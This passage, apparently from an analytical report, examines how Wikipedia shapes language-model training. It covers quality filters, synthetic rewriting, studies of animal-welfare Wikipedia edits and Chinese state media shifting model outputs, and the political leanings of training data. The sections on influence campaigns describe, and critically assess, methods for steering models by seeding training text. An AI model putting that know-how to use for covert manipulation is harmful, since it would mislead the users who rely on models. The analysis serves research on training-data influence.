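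SYNTH's way of answering, however, comes from PleIAs. The company designed a fifth of the examples to end in a refusal, a correction or a hedge, because a model trained only on confident answers learns to answer everything. If a model trained on SYNTH hedges, that design is a more likely cause than NPOV.

Small models also learned more from the generated text than from the articles. PleIAs trained two otherwise identical models, one on SYNTH and one on English Wikipedia, repeated about 17 times. The Wikipedia model couldn't answer multiple-choice questions in a valid format until it had some post-training. Even then, the SYNTH model led by 16 to 17 points on multiple-choice tests and by 11 to 14 on open-ended ones. These tests measure knowledge and skill, not how neutrally either model writes. *It's All Training* also cites a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 trained on a trillion tokens of study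 material generated from Wikipedia, more than a hundred times the size of English Wikipedia.

Training data can have Wikipedia's style without containing its articles. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) had a model rewrite ordinary web pages as well-structured English, with Wikipedia as an example of the style. Suppose a forum post says that everybody in the valley knows the company hid the dead fish. The rewritten version might read "The company is widely believed to have concealed the fish deaths." This kind of rewriting passes on the tone of NPOV but not the verifiability, because the claim still has no source.

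Developers now rewrite training text on an enormous scale, though most of this work has no stated connection to Wikipedia. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) produced 486 billion tokens of rephrased web text. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes about 6.5 trillion, more than all of Olmo 3's pretraining data. *It's All Training* notes that many leading laboratories have built such datasets but have not made them public, so it is unknown how much of this text starts from Wikipedia.

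### How a filter learns from Wikipedia

Most of Common Crawl is poor training material, such as spam, menus and lists of products. Developers therefore use a quality filter, a program that scores each page to determine whether it enters the training data. They build the filter using examples of good text, which for several years usually included Wikipedia.

Brown and colleagues built GPT-3's filter by training a simple classifier to tell good text from bad by the words in each document. The good examples came from Wikipedia, a collection of books, and WebText, a set of pages that users of the forum Reddit had linked to. The bad examples came from raw Common Crawl. Such a classifier gives every word a weight, positive if the word is more common in the good examples and negative if it is more common in the bad ones. It adds up the weights of the words on a page and converts the sum into a score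 *s* between 0 and 1.

GPT-3's developers didn't want only pages that resembled their examples, so they let some low scorers through at random. Their rule works out to this chance of keeping a page:

P(keep) = 1 / (2 − s)⁹

A page that scores 1 always gets in. The chance is 42% at a score of 0.9, under 3% at 0.5, and one in 512 at 0. This filtering and the removal of duplicates reduced 45 terabytes of text to 570 gigabytes.

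Another kind of filter uses perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. Developers train a small model on Wikipedia alone and then have it predict each word of a web page from the few words before it:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σ ln p(wᵢ | preceding words) )

Here N is the number of words and p is the probability that the model gave to the word that came next. If that probability is typically one in 50, the perplexity is 50. A page written like an encyclopedia has a low perplexity, and a page of slang or product codes has a high one. According to *Dolma* (2024), a filter of this type, which LLaMA's developers used, measures similarity to Wikipedia's text.

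Touvron and colleagues added a further filter for LLaMA, the one most closely connected to Wikipedia's sourcing rules. They trained a classifier to distinguish web pages that Wikipedia articles cite from random web pages, then discarded every page that it did not class as a likely reference. The remaining pages made up 67% of LLaMA's training mix, compared with 4.5% for Wikipedia itself.

Wikipedia's editors influenced the selection of text they had never seen. When they accepted a newspaper report on the Hesk Dam as a source but rejected a resident's blog, the report became an example of good text, and other pages that read like it were more likely to enter LLaMA's training data.

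A classifier of this kind uses only the text, though, so it cannot account for whether the publisher checks facts or prints corrections, as Wikipedia's editors would. It could accept an invented story written like a newspaper article and reject an accurate eyewitness account written like a diary.

### Which pages such filters keep

Lucy and colleagues tested how these filters affect real websites. They collected 10.3 million sites with an "about" page and used those pages to identify each site's subject, whether a person or an organisation ran it, what job or role the person claimed, and their location. Then they ran ten filters on another page from each site. Six of the filters score quality, and the other four only detect whether a page is in English.

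Lucy and colleagues compared the pages each filter would keep if it kept only its top-scoring 10%. If subject made no difference, each filter would keep about 10% of the pages on every subject. The filter based on Wikipedia's references kept 28% of the pages from news and media sites, the highest share for any subject. When it instead removed the lowest-scoring 10%, it removed 21% of personal blogs and 20% of sites about furniture and jewellery.

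By contrast, a filter trained on Wikipedia's articles kept the highest shares of text on research and universities (26%) and film production (25%), which Wikipedia covers heavily. Developers who use the articles as a standard therefore seem to get more text on the subjects that Wikipedia covers, while those who use the references get more from the publications that its editors trust.

Results also varied with the occupation of the person behind the page. The reference-based filter kept 32% of pages by correspondents and 30% of those by historians and mayors, while it removed about a quarter of those by quilters, crafters and home inspectors. The article-based filter kept 35% of pages by people who called themselves laureates and removed about 20% of those by dental assistants and by women who called themselves "momma". Across all filters that compare pages with a reference collection, sites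 by people in less prestigious occupations did worse. Lucy and colleagues call this relationship small but significant. Subject matter had a much stronger effect and may partly explain the relationship, since people tend to write about their work.

Nearly all ten filters scored individuals' pages above organisations' pages, because organisations' pages tend to be short and repetitive. When subject was held constant, the reference-based filter was the only exception. Wikipedia's rules, which rank personal websites low, may explain this exception, although Lucy and colleagues did not test that explanation.

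The study's most striking geographical finding concerns language detectors. One removed pages from Eastern Asia 2.4 times as often as pages from Northern Europe. All four detectors gave Asian pages the lowest scores of any continent, even after Lucy and colleagues controlled for subject. The detectors sometimes mistook English text for another language because it contained foreign names, and they penalised pages that really were in two languages. A developer could lose those pages whether or not they trained on Wikipedia. Lucy and colleagues also found no significant relationship between a country's wealth and the filter scores of its pages.

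The perplexity filter only partly fits this distinction. Its ranking of subjects was close to that of one of the language detectors (a correlation of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement) and much less like that of the classifier, which was also trained on Wikipedia (0.38). The filter may partly measure whether a page consists of ordinary English sentences. "Similar to Wikipedia" can therefore mean quite different things depending on how a filter measures it.

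Lucy and colleagues tested each filter separately, whereas developers apply several in a row, and they did not train models on the results.

In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt GPT-3's filter from its published description and ran it on 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. They could match each school's scores with census data by using its address.

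Schools in richer, better-educated and more urban areas got higher scores. Each of the following went with an increase of about one percentage point in a school's average score, with the other factors held constant:

- an urban share of the population 14 points higher
- a share of adults with degrees 17 points higher
- a doubling of house prices
- a school four times as large

These effects are small, and all the factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools, but the effects add up. Suppose two schools are the same size, but one is in a county that is 50 percentage points more urban, and its neighbourhood has a graduate share 34 percentage points higher and house prices four times as high. The estimates put that school's average score about 7.5 points higher. GPT-3's selection rule then magnifies the difference, making an article that scores 0.375 about one and a half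 times as likely to be selected as one that scores 0.30.

An article's content affected its score much more than its school's address did. Among opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food, and those about sport scored 25 points higher. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered an article's score by 5 points. That is consistent with Wikipedia's norm against writing from personal experience, but news reports and many books avoid the first person too. Wikipedia made up only a third of the good examples used to train the rebuilt filter, so we can't tell from Gururangan and colleagues' results what Wikipedia contributed.

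The study also compared the filter with other judgements of quality. Articles from news outlets that fact-checkers rate as unreliable scored no differently from articles by reliable outlets. In a set of English exams, the essay question predicted the filter's score far better than the examiner's mark did. Among Pulitzer Prize-winning books, non-fiction and novels scored high, while poetry and plays scored low.

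Wikipedia's editors would accept the reliable news outlets and reject most of the unreliable ones, but a filter partly modelled on their work could not tell the two apart. Nobody seems to have run the same test on LLaMA's reference-based filter. It might do better because its examples are the pages Wikipedia cites, though it would still classify pages by their wording alone. On this evidence, filters pass on Wikipedia's subjects and formal style, but hardly any of its rules of evidence.

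### Does Wikipedia still define quality?

In 2024 DataComp-LM directly tested how the choice of good examples affects model performance. It trained several filters that differed only in those examples, used each to keep the best 10% of the same web collection, and trained a model with 7 billion parameters (its adjustable internal numbers) on each result. It averaged each model's scores on 22 tasks, on a scale where 0 means guessing and 100 means perfect.

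| Examples of good text | Score |
|---|---|
| Instruction data and Reddit explanations | 41.0 |
| Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit, as for GPT-3 | 37.5 |
| Wikipedia alone | 35.7 |
| Pages linked from Reddit alone | 34.7 |

Using Wikipedia alone as the standard worked rather badly. In a separate comparison at the same model size, RefinedWeb, a web collection built with simple rules and no classifier, scored 36.9. The two comparisons used slightly different text, but using Wikipedia as the standard may have been no better than having no standard.

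Some of the winning examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of requests and answers, mostly written by models, for training assistants. The others were popular answers from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) describes the combination as dominated by instructions and question-and-answer text rather than encyclopedic prose. The selection principle also differs, because Reddit's users vote for the answers they like.

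A filter trained this way can reverse the preference for news seen in LLaMA's reference-based filter, which gave news sites some of its highest scores. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) examined pages that a filter trained this way had given almost no chance of being good. Many were well written and informative. The paper suggests that the filter had learned to treat the format of a news article, or any format other than question and answer, as a sign of low quality.

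Other developers have made similar changes. IBM's *GneissWeb* (2025) combines DataComp-LM's filter with one trained on synthetic text and on pages that a model had rated as educational. The filter for *Gaperon* (2025), a set of French and English models, was trained on web pages that Meta's Llama 3.1 had labelled as low, medium or high quality.

Olmo 3 uses DataComp-LM's two sources and adds UltraChat, a collection of dialogues that models wrote, and WildChat, a collection of real people's conversations with ChatGPT. Ettinger and colleagues then sorted the web pages in each of 24 subject areas by score, dropped the lowest-scoring pages and repeated the highest-scoring ones. So a web page that reads like a good chatbot answer could appear in Olmo 3's training data up to seven times, while Wikipedia articles appeared less than once on average.

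The claim that Wikipedia defines quality in training data was fair for LLaMA and partly fair for GPT-3, whose developers also used books and Reddit links. It is out of date for the recent open datasets. Developers of closed models may or may not still define quality this way, though they can read about the same experiments.

Wikipedia may still have some influence on the new filters at one remove. The models that wrote the example conversations had probably trained on Wikipedia, and chatbots' level, impersonal explanations do resemble its articles. But the companies that made those chatbots also trained them to answer in a particular way, and no study has separated the two influences. (Whether training on Wikipedia changes how a model behaves at all is a question for experiments on models, not on filters.)

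Filters may also become less important. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) trained models on a pool of 670 million tokens of web text and on five filtered versions of it. With enough training steps, models of 330 million parameters or more did better when trained on the unfiltered text than on any filtered version. The pool was so small that the models went over the same text many times, and filtering left them even less to learn from. Developers with trillions of tokens to choose from don't have this shortage yet. If they run short of new text, they will have a reason to filter less, whatever examples of good text their filters use.

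Wikipedia has a stronger influence on the tests that developers use to decide which data are good. Brown and colleagues note that SQuAD, a common reading test, takes its passages from Wikipedia, and that another test, Natural Questions, tends to require very detailed knowledge of the encyclopedia. When Ettinger and colleagues tested their Wikipedia exercises, scores improved mainly on reading tests, including SQuAD, and the exercises were used to train Olmo 3.

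## Does editing Wikipedia change what a model learns?

Editing a Wikipedia article changes a little of the text that later models may train on. The effect on a model could be tiny, since Wikipedia supplied only 0.04% of Olmo 3's pretraining data. However, one study of a real editing campaign reports an effect.

### The animal-welfare edits

The Pro-Animal Wikipedians are a loose group of volunteers who add sourced material about the treatment of animals to articles on fast-food chains, supermarkets, politicians and similar subjects. In *Small edits, large models*, Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026) studied 125 of the group's edits across 115 articles. They wrote 80 questions about animal welfare, such as what a restaurant's chicken welfare policy is, and 90 other questions about the same companies and people, such as how many stores a supermarket has. They used three methods to look for a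 connection between the edits and the questions.

One method, TrackStar, uses gradients. For any piece of text, the training program can calculate how to adjust each of a model's internal numbers to make that text more likely. The full list of adjustments is the text's gradient. TrackStar compares the gradient of a document with the gradient of a question, in simplified form like this:

score = (g_d · g_q) / (|g_d| |g_q|)

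A score near 1 means learning the document would push the model in almost the same direction as learning the question, while a score near 0 means the two are unrelated.

Brazilek and colleagues ran TrackStar on Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. They paired 36 passages about animal welfare with 36 passages on other subjects from the same articles, such as a company's history or finances, and ranked all 72 for each question. By chance, the welfare passages would fill half of the top five places on average. They filled 68% of those places for questions about animal welfare and 52% for other questions.

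Another method, MAGIC, estimates how much worse a model would predict a question if one document had been missing from its training:

influence of d = loss on q without d − loss on q with every document

Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so lower is better here too. Retraining the model once for every document would take a long time, so MAGIC works backwards through the recorded steps of a single training run. Brazilek and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, a smaller model, on 118 passages from the edits and 118 random passages from elsewhere in Wikipedia. They did this five times, with the documents in a different order each time. In every run, the ten most influential documents for the welfare questions all came from the edits. For the other questions, four to six of the top ten came from the edits.

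Finally, they trained one copy of the small model only on the edits and another only on the random passages. On animal-welfare text, the copy trained on the edits had a perplexity of 8.4, 32% lower than the other copy's 12.4. The original model's perplexity was 11.9.

Brazilek and colleagues conclude that a small, coordinated campaign measurably changes how models handle the topics it covers, and that this has already happened to the chatbots people use.

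### What the experiments compared

None of the three methods compared a model trained on an article with the edit to one trained on the same article without it.

TrackStar can score text that the model never trained on, and the paper doesn't date the edits, so some may be newer than Llama 3.1's training data. The ranking also covered only the 72 chosen passages, so the 68% is not a share of the most influential documents in Llama 3.1's full training data.

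The example questions in the paper come without answers, so the gradients and losses apparently reflect how well the model predicts the wording of the question. Some of the questions are little more than a company's name followed by "animal welfare", so it is unsurprising that passages about animal welfare help a model predict those words.

The random passages made this even easier. Suppose the question is "Hesk Dam salmon" and the training set contains one paragraph about the dam's salmon and another about a medieval bishop. The salmon paragraph will have more influence whoever wrote it, and a press release from the dam's operator might have as much. Brazilek and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the group's framing from that of animal-welfare text in general. They didn't use earlier versions of the same articles as controls because those would share names and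 topics with the edits and blur the contrast. But an editor who wants to influence a model needs that comparison, because the model will be trained on the rest of the article anyway.

TrackStar's controls were better because they came from the same articles. Passages about a company's history or store locations should have scored higher than the welfare passages on questions about its history and stores, but the two tied. Either the control passages seldom matched the questions, or the method misses much of what makes a document relevant.

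The paper's abstract says that the perplexity test used "held-out" text, which the model had not trained on, but the description of the method mentions only the two sets that the copies trained on. If the copies were tested on those sets, part of the improvement is memorisation. The copy trained on random passages also improved at predicting its own kind of text, with a perplexity of 11.4 against 16.1 for the other copy. The test therefore mostly confirms that models get better at predicting the kind of text they train on.

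MAGIC's estimates look sound within the small experiment. Brazilek and colleagues checked them by leaving out subsets of the documents, and the predicted and actual effects fell in the same order in all ten runs. The p-value they report, below 10⁻²³, can't be right, because five subsets have only 120 possible orders, but ten perfect matches are still very unlikely to be luck. The effect of a single edit was small, though. On average, an edit lowered the loss on welfare questions by 0.003 to 0.004 more than a random passage did. If that is the usual loss per token, the difference is less than half a percent of perplexity, in a training set where edits made up half of the documents.

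The edits also had slightly more influence than the random passages on the unrelated questions. The difference was 6 to 30 times smaller than on the welfare questions, but it was statistically significant in four of the five runs, so the paper's claim of "no effect" is too strong.

Gnauck belongs to the Pro-Animal Wikipedians, and the paper discloses that its authors work with animal-welfare organisations. These ties don't make the measurements wrong, but the conclusions go well beyond what was measured. The paper lists as a limitation that it measured prediction, not a chatbot's replies.

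Its most influential edits tended to give concrete, dated facts, such as a restaurant group's commitment to phase out eggs from battery cages and a charity's later criticism of its slow progress. Brief statements of a politician's position and scorecard ratings were less influential. If this holds in real pretraining, editors would have more success adding facts to a model's coverage of a subject than changing its attitude towards it. Wikipedia's verifiability rule already pushes editors towards facts of this kind.

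### The edits' share of a real training run

The experiments gave the edits far more prominence than they would have in pretraining. Assume that each edit is 300 tokens long, roughly a long paragraph or two short ones. Their share of a training mix the size of Olmo 3's would then be:

(125 × 300) / 5.93 trillion ≈ 6 in a billion

In the fine-tuning experiment they were half of the documents, a share about 80 million times as large. Even at 1,000 tokens each, the edits would be only about 21 of every billion tokens.

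Brazilek and colleagues reach a much more hopeful figure. They imagine a leading model that trains on 15 trillion tokens, and compare it with a small model that trains on 1 trillion. The raw difference is a factor of 15. They then assume that developers give Wikipedia three times its natural weight, and that training goes over it three times:

15 trillion / (3 × 3 × 1 trillion) ≈ 1.7

After allowing for uncertainty, they put the real dilution at 2 to 5 times and argue that the effect they measured would survive it.

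The calculation has the wrong starting point because the effect of the edits was measured mainly in a fine-tuning run of 236 documents, not in a pretraining run of 1 trillion tokens. The edits would be vastly more diluted in the training data of a leading model.

It also seems to count repetition twice, since developers usually give a source extra weight by repeating it, as OpenAI did with Wikipedia for GPT-3. Counting the repetition once would give a factor of 5 instead of 1.7.

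Not all developers still repeat Wikipedia in their training data. The paper says that every known pretraining mix gives Wikipedia extra weight, but Olmo 3's did not, and its copy of Wikipedia includes no edits made after March 2023. Even if a model trained on each edit nine times, the edits would make up only about 22 of every billion tokens in a training run of 15 trillion.

An edit that makes up a tiny share of the training data may still have an effect, because the amount of other text on the same subject matters more. If only ten web pages mention a supermarket's promise to stop selling eggs from caged hens, a Wikipedia paragraph and its copies could be a large part of what a model learns about the promise, but the paragraph will hardly matter if ten thousand pages mention it.

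Brazilek and colleagues point out that newspapers, trade magazines and charities report the same promises, and argue that this coverage reinforces the edits. The coverage probably does help a model remember the promises, but the model could also have learned about them from it without the edits. That weakens the case that the edits changed what the model learned. An edit should matter most for a fact that few others have written about. Wikipedia's rules limit how far editors can exploit this, because a reliable source must have published the fact first.

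### A stronger case from state media

There is better evidence that an organised group can influence models through their training text, but it concerns governments and far more text. *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), by Waight, Yang and colleagues, combines six studies, most of them about China.

The researchers first looked for state-coordinated news in CulturaX, an open collection of web text for training models. They compared its documents with about 530,000 newspaper articles that followed government scripts and another 199,000 articles from an app that teaches the ideas of Xi Jinping. Of CulturaX's 189 million Chinese-language documents, 1.64% shared long stretches of wording with these articles. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%.

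Only 0.04% of the Chinese documents came from Wikipedia's own site, while about 41 times as many matched state-coordinated news. That comparison overstates the gap, because it counts copies of the news articles on any website but no copies of Wikipedia. When Waight and colleagues searched for Wikipedia's wording in the same way, the ratio fell to 12. Only 12% of the documents that matched state-coordinated news came from known government or news sites, so most of this text entered the collection through other websites.

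The researchers then trained copies of Llama 2 13b, a Meta model that had seen little Chinese, on one of three kinds of additional text: scripted news, other state-controlled news on similar topics from the same years, or ordinary Chinese web text. After the same English-language training as an assistant, each copy answered 144 political questions. With 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The other state-controlled news and the web text had weaker effects.

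When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes. The model trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered no and described China as a democratic country. The model trained on the same amount of unscripted news described the political system as a hybrid.

| | Animal-welfare edits | Chinese state media |
|---|---|---|
| Text added in the experiment | 118 passages | 6,400 to 64,000 articles |
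| Text used for comparison | Random Wikipedia passages | Other state-controlled news on similar topics, and web text |
| Outcome measured | Prediction of text | Answers to questions |
| Share of real training text | About 6 in a billion tokens, by the estimate above | 1.64% of Chinese documents in CulturaX |

This experiment compares scripted with unscripted news, which Brazilek and colleagues' study does not. Both kinds of article covered the same sort of events, so the difference in the answers comes from how the articles were written, not from their subjects alone. The experiment still exaggerates the effect in one respect, because the news came late in the model's training and later text tends to have more influence.

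To see whether commercial chatbots show the same pattern, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 questions about Chinese politics in Chinese and in English. Nine assistants compared the answers in translation, without knowing which language each had come from. They judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable to China 75% of the time, compared with 53% for questions that were not about China.

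The last study extended this to 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of its national language's speakers. The less free a country's press, the more answers in its own language tended to favour its government, relative to answers in English. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* describes the same pattern in a newer audit of GPT-5.5 covering 38 countries.

Countries without a free press differ from others in many ways, and people there may write more cautiously about their rulers even when no official tells them what to write. Waight and colleagues asked about the United States and China in the same languages and did not find the pattern, which rules out the possibility that these languages simply produce warmer answers about every government. The six studies together make a good case, though the researchers admit that no single one is decisive and that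 they can't know how closely their experiment resembles commercial training.

Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have the most influence when it produces a lot of text, repeats its key phrases consistently, and writes in a language that has little other training text and is spoken mainly in one country. The animal-welfare campaign meets none of these conditions. It produced a few hundred paragraphs at most, each about a different company or person, in English, which has more training text than any other language.

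### Does text count for more because it comes from Wikipedia?

The dilution estimate gives every token equal weight. If models learned more from a Wikipedia paragraph than from the same paragraph on a blog, a few edits could matter more than their share of the training data suggests.

In ordinary pretraining, a model gets a document's text without a label that says where it came from. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the website's domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each document for the first 90% of training. They left it out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without it. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way on 160 billion tokens did as well as an ordinary one trained on 240 billion. It averaged 56.7 across ten tests, compared with 55.7 for an ordinary model trained on the same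 amount of text.

The gain was just as large when Gao and colleagues replaced every domain name with a random string of characters. Labels that grouped documents by site were enough, without the name "Wikipedia" or anything the model might have learned about the site elsewhere. The gain therefore doesn't show that models learn to trust good sources.

Other experiments also found that web addresses help, but their detailed results differ. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that a model trained with full addresses needed 60 billion tokens to match an ordinary one trained on 100 billion, while labels for quality or topic made no noticeable difference. Gao and colleagues had found topic labels almost as useful as domain names. They also found little difference between the domain name and the full address, whereas in *Beyond URLs* (2025) the domain name alone helped less than the full address.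 The most relevant result here is that telling a model a document was good didn't make it learn noticeably faster.

Labels can change how a model writes, though. When Gao and colleagues put en.wikipedia.org before a prompt, the model produced much less toxic language. This also worked, but less well, on a model trained without labels. The model trained with labels scored 7.3 points higher on a test of common sense when the questions followed the name of a trivia site than when they followed the name of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. So models associate Wikipedia's name with a way of writing, which is different from giving more weight to Wikipedia's claims than to others.

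An experiment on belief addresses the question more directly. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, gave famous people meaningless aliases and fine-tuned a model on statements such as "xyz is Cleopatra". Each statement began with one of two random tags. With one tag, the statement was true, and the training set's answers to questions about "xyz" fitted Cleopatra. With the other, the answers never fitted the person named.

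The researchers then trained the model on statements about new aliases, all true, without any questions. Afterwards, it answered questions about an alias better if the statement about it had carried the previously reliable tag. The model had learned to take in more from one source than from another without being told which to trust.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that the same could happen with Wikipedia and 4chan, because a Wikipedia article is more useful than a 4chan post for predicting other text, though they did not test this. The effect in their experiment was small, but it grew with model size and first became noticeable at about 1 billion parameters. It weakened when the tags were less consistent. On one test, statements with a new tag did better than those with the reliable one, which the researchers can't explain.

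Real Wikipedia text has no such tag once developers have removed the web address. A model would have to recognise the text by its style, which many other websites copy. If models do give extra weight to text that reads like an encyclopedia, they would probably give it to a hoax in the same style too. It is reasonable to hypothesise that models give extra weight to Wikipedia's claims, but nobody has tested this on real articles.

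### The dispute over advocacy editing

Brazilek and colleagues recommend Wikipedia editing to advocacy groups as a cheap way to influence AI, and suggest that several hundred well-placed edits would have more effect than the first 125. Even if such a campaign works, Wikipedia's rules may not permit it.

The paper describes the group's edits as factual and within policy, and says they survived normal review by other editors. There is a decent case for the edits. If newspapers reported that a restaurant chain broke a promise about battery cages, leaving that out of the chain's article could itself be a bias. Volunteers have always written about what they care about, and Women in Red also organises volunteers to change what Wikipedia covers, by writing women's biographies.

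But a well-sourced claim must also meet the due weight rule. Brazilek and colleagues mention that in some articles the group's addition made up most of the text. That may be fine in an article about an animal-welfare committee but would probably be too much in one about a small company. They did not compare the articles with their sources, so we can't tell from the paper whether the additions met the rule. The people who chose the 115 articles also had one subject in mind, and an editor who reviews a single paragraph won't notice the pattern.

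Wikipedia's sockpuppetry policy mainly concerns people who use several accounts to deceive others, but it also prohibits recruiting people, on the site or elsewhere, "in order to influence decisions on Wikipedia" (2024 wording). Editors call such recruits meatpuppets.

The rule is about disputes, so a group that teaches newcomers to add sourced paragraphs isn't clearly breaking it. But if an editor removed a paragraph about hens and five members of the group came to the talk page to demand its return, they would be trying to influence a decision. The policy lets other editors give new accounts less weight or treat several people who act alike as one. It also says closely connected editors who work on the same articles should disclose the connection. Brazilek and colleagues don't describe how the Pro-Animal Wikipedians behave in disputes, so there is no evidence that they broke the rule.

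Breaches are hard to prove because recruitment can happen in private. In 2024, editors asked Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee, which rules on serious conduct disputes, to hear a case about articles on the Israel-Arab conflict. They alleged that a group had coordinated pro-Palestinian editing through a Discord chat and a mailing list. Much of the evidence was private, and the committee declined the case, as Bluerasberry, Bri and QuicoleJR (2024) report in *Open letter to WMF about court case breaks one thousand signatures*.

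Wikipedia's content rules apply to the text regardless of motive, so a well-sourced paragraph about hens is acceptable whether its author wants to inform readers or influence a chatbot. Egg producers can add well-sourced paragraphs too. The present evidence suggests that a campaign of this size would influence people who read the articles, and chatbots that look them up while answering, much more than it would influence what a model learns in pretraining.

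## How much survives the training that turns a model into an assistant?

Ordinary users can notice what a model learned from Wikipedia in pretraining only if it survives post-training. Developers need far less text for post-training than for pretraining, but they choose it to shape the model's answers.

The two most relevant studies track the political opinions that models express, and neither isolates Wikipedia's influence. They seem at first to disagree about where those opinions come from.

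### Political opinions in the training data

Chatbots tend to give left-leaning answers to political questions. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) looked for the source in the training data of three families of open models. They drew random samples from each dataset, excluding code, mathematics and non-English text. Two language models labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

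| Training data | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Olmo 3, midtraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Olmo 3, supervised fine-tuning | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Olmo 3, preference optimization | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

More than 93% of the documents in every collection were neutral. The post-training data contained fewer political documents, but those leaned left much more heavily.

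When tested on American news articles that people had already rated, the two models correctly labeled 59% of the left-leaning articles and 75% of the right-leaning ones, so the real imbalance may be larger than their labels show. But their instructions gave "estate tax" as an example of left-leaning language. Like the early index of Wikipedia's slant, the models may therefore have labeled a page left-leaning partly because it used the tax's legal name.

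Ceron and colleagues then compared the data with the models on eight policy issues, such as social welfare and migration. For the data, they counted the documents that supported a policy (S) and those that opposed it (O):

stance = (S − O) / (S + O)

If 60 documents support a larger welfare state and 40 oppose it, the stance is 0.2.

The models were tested on 239 statements from voting-advice websites in seven European countries, such as one saying that childcare should be free for at least three days a week. Each model was given each statement in six wordings, combined with 12 versions of the instructions, and answered every combination 30 times, for a total of 2,160 answers per statement. A score near 1 or −1 means the model's answers were consistently on one side, and a score near 0 means they were split between the two sides.

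The models' stances correlated with those in their training data at 0.88 on average. For Olmo 3, the only family with data from every stage, the correlation was already 0.92 between the base model and its pretraining data, and it was 0.96 between the fine-tuned model and the fine-tuning data. Pythia was the exception, with a statistically insignificant correlation of 0.66, because many of its answers were unusable.

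Ceron and colleagues say that a correlation doesn't show that the data caused the opinions. Their correlation is also easier to get than it looks, because four of the eight issues describe broadly left-wing policies and four describe right-wing ones. Any two sources that lean left will tend to score high on the same four and low on the others. If a dataset scores 0.5 on every left-wing issue and −0.5 on every right-wing one, and a model scores 0.1 and −0.1, the correlation is a perfect 1, although the model's opinions are only one-fifth as strong.

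The pretraining collections also resemble one another, with an average correlation of 0.96, so Falcon's answers would probably match Olmo 3's data, which Falcon wasn't trained on, almost as well as they match Falcon's own data.

Wikipedia can have directly supplied very little of this political text. Its own files made up 0.04% of Olmo 3's pretraining tokens, while about 6% of the sampled documents were political. Even if every Wikipedia article were political, they would account for less than 1% of the political text, assuming political documents are about as long as others. Copies and paraphrases on other sites would add to that share.

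### What fine-tuning changes

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked how the answers of small Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models changed during post-training. They asked the models 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics, from a collection written by people in 75 countries. One question was "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?"

Each model answered every question five times in its own words. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then estimated the probability that an answer supported, opposed or stayed neutral on the topic. The average over all answers on a topic gives the model's position:

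position = (average p(support), average p(neutral), average p(oppose))

Bhatia and colleagues call a change in any of these numbers a drift. If the neutral figure rises from 0.30 to 0.68, the drift is 0.38. They checked 100 of GPT-4o's judgements by hand and agreed with 92% of them. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same label as GPT-4o about 93% of the time.

They fine-tuned copies of the same base models on two popular collections of requests and answers. WildChat, which also helped train Olmo 3's quality filter, contains real people's conversations with ChatGPT. Alpaca contains made-up tasks with answers from an older OpenAI model.

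On immigration, fine-tuning Llama-3-3B on WildChat raised the neutral figure by 0.38, and nearly all of that rise came in the first 9% of training. Fine-tuning on Alpaca raised it by only 0.01 but raised support for immigration by 0.15. The datasets differ in the same way. Among the examples closest to the test questions, 72.3% of WildChat's were neutral, while 67% of Alpaca's were supportive.

Neither collection was meant to teach political values. Their makers wanted models to follow instructions, and the attitudes came along with the examples.

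### Neutrality copied from a chatbot

WildChat's answers came from GPT-3.5, which tended not to take sides, and a model trained to imitate those answers will do the same. This simple explanation could account for neutral answers without Wikipedia. An assistant fine-tuned on the answers of another company's chatbot can inherit that chatbot's manner even if the assistant's own pretraining data contained no encyclopedia.

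GPT-3.5 may have learned some of that manner from Wikipedia. But Alpaca's answers also came from an OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, which had presumably trained on many of the same Wikipedia articles, and those answers mostly took the supportive side. So pretraining on Wikipedia was not enough to make a model's answers neutral. The answers may differ because OpenAI post-trained the two models differently, or because WildChat's users often brought up politics while Alpaca's requests were mostly routine tasks.

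The neutral label can also cover both answers that decline to take a position and answers that describe the positions other people hold. Suppose a user asks whether a dam should be removed. One chatbot replies that it has no opinion and that the matter is complex. Another reports what fisheries scientists, the operator and the valley's residents have argued, and how much support each position has. A scheme that labels answers as support, neutral or oppose would probably count both as neutral, but only the second does what NPOV asks. Bhatia and colleagues describe GPT-3.5's neutral answers as similar to refusals, which suggests that models trained on WildChat learned more of the first kind than the second.

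### What preference optimization changes

After fine-tuning, Bhatia and colleagues trained the models on pairs of answers in which one was marked as better. They compared three methods on two standard collections of such pairs and concluded that this stage changed the models' positions little or not at all.

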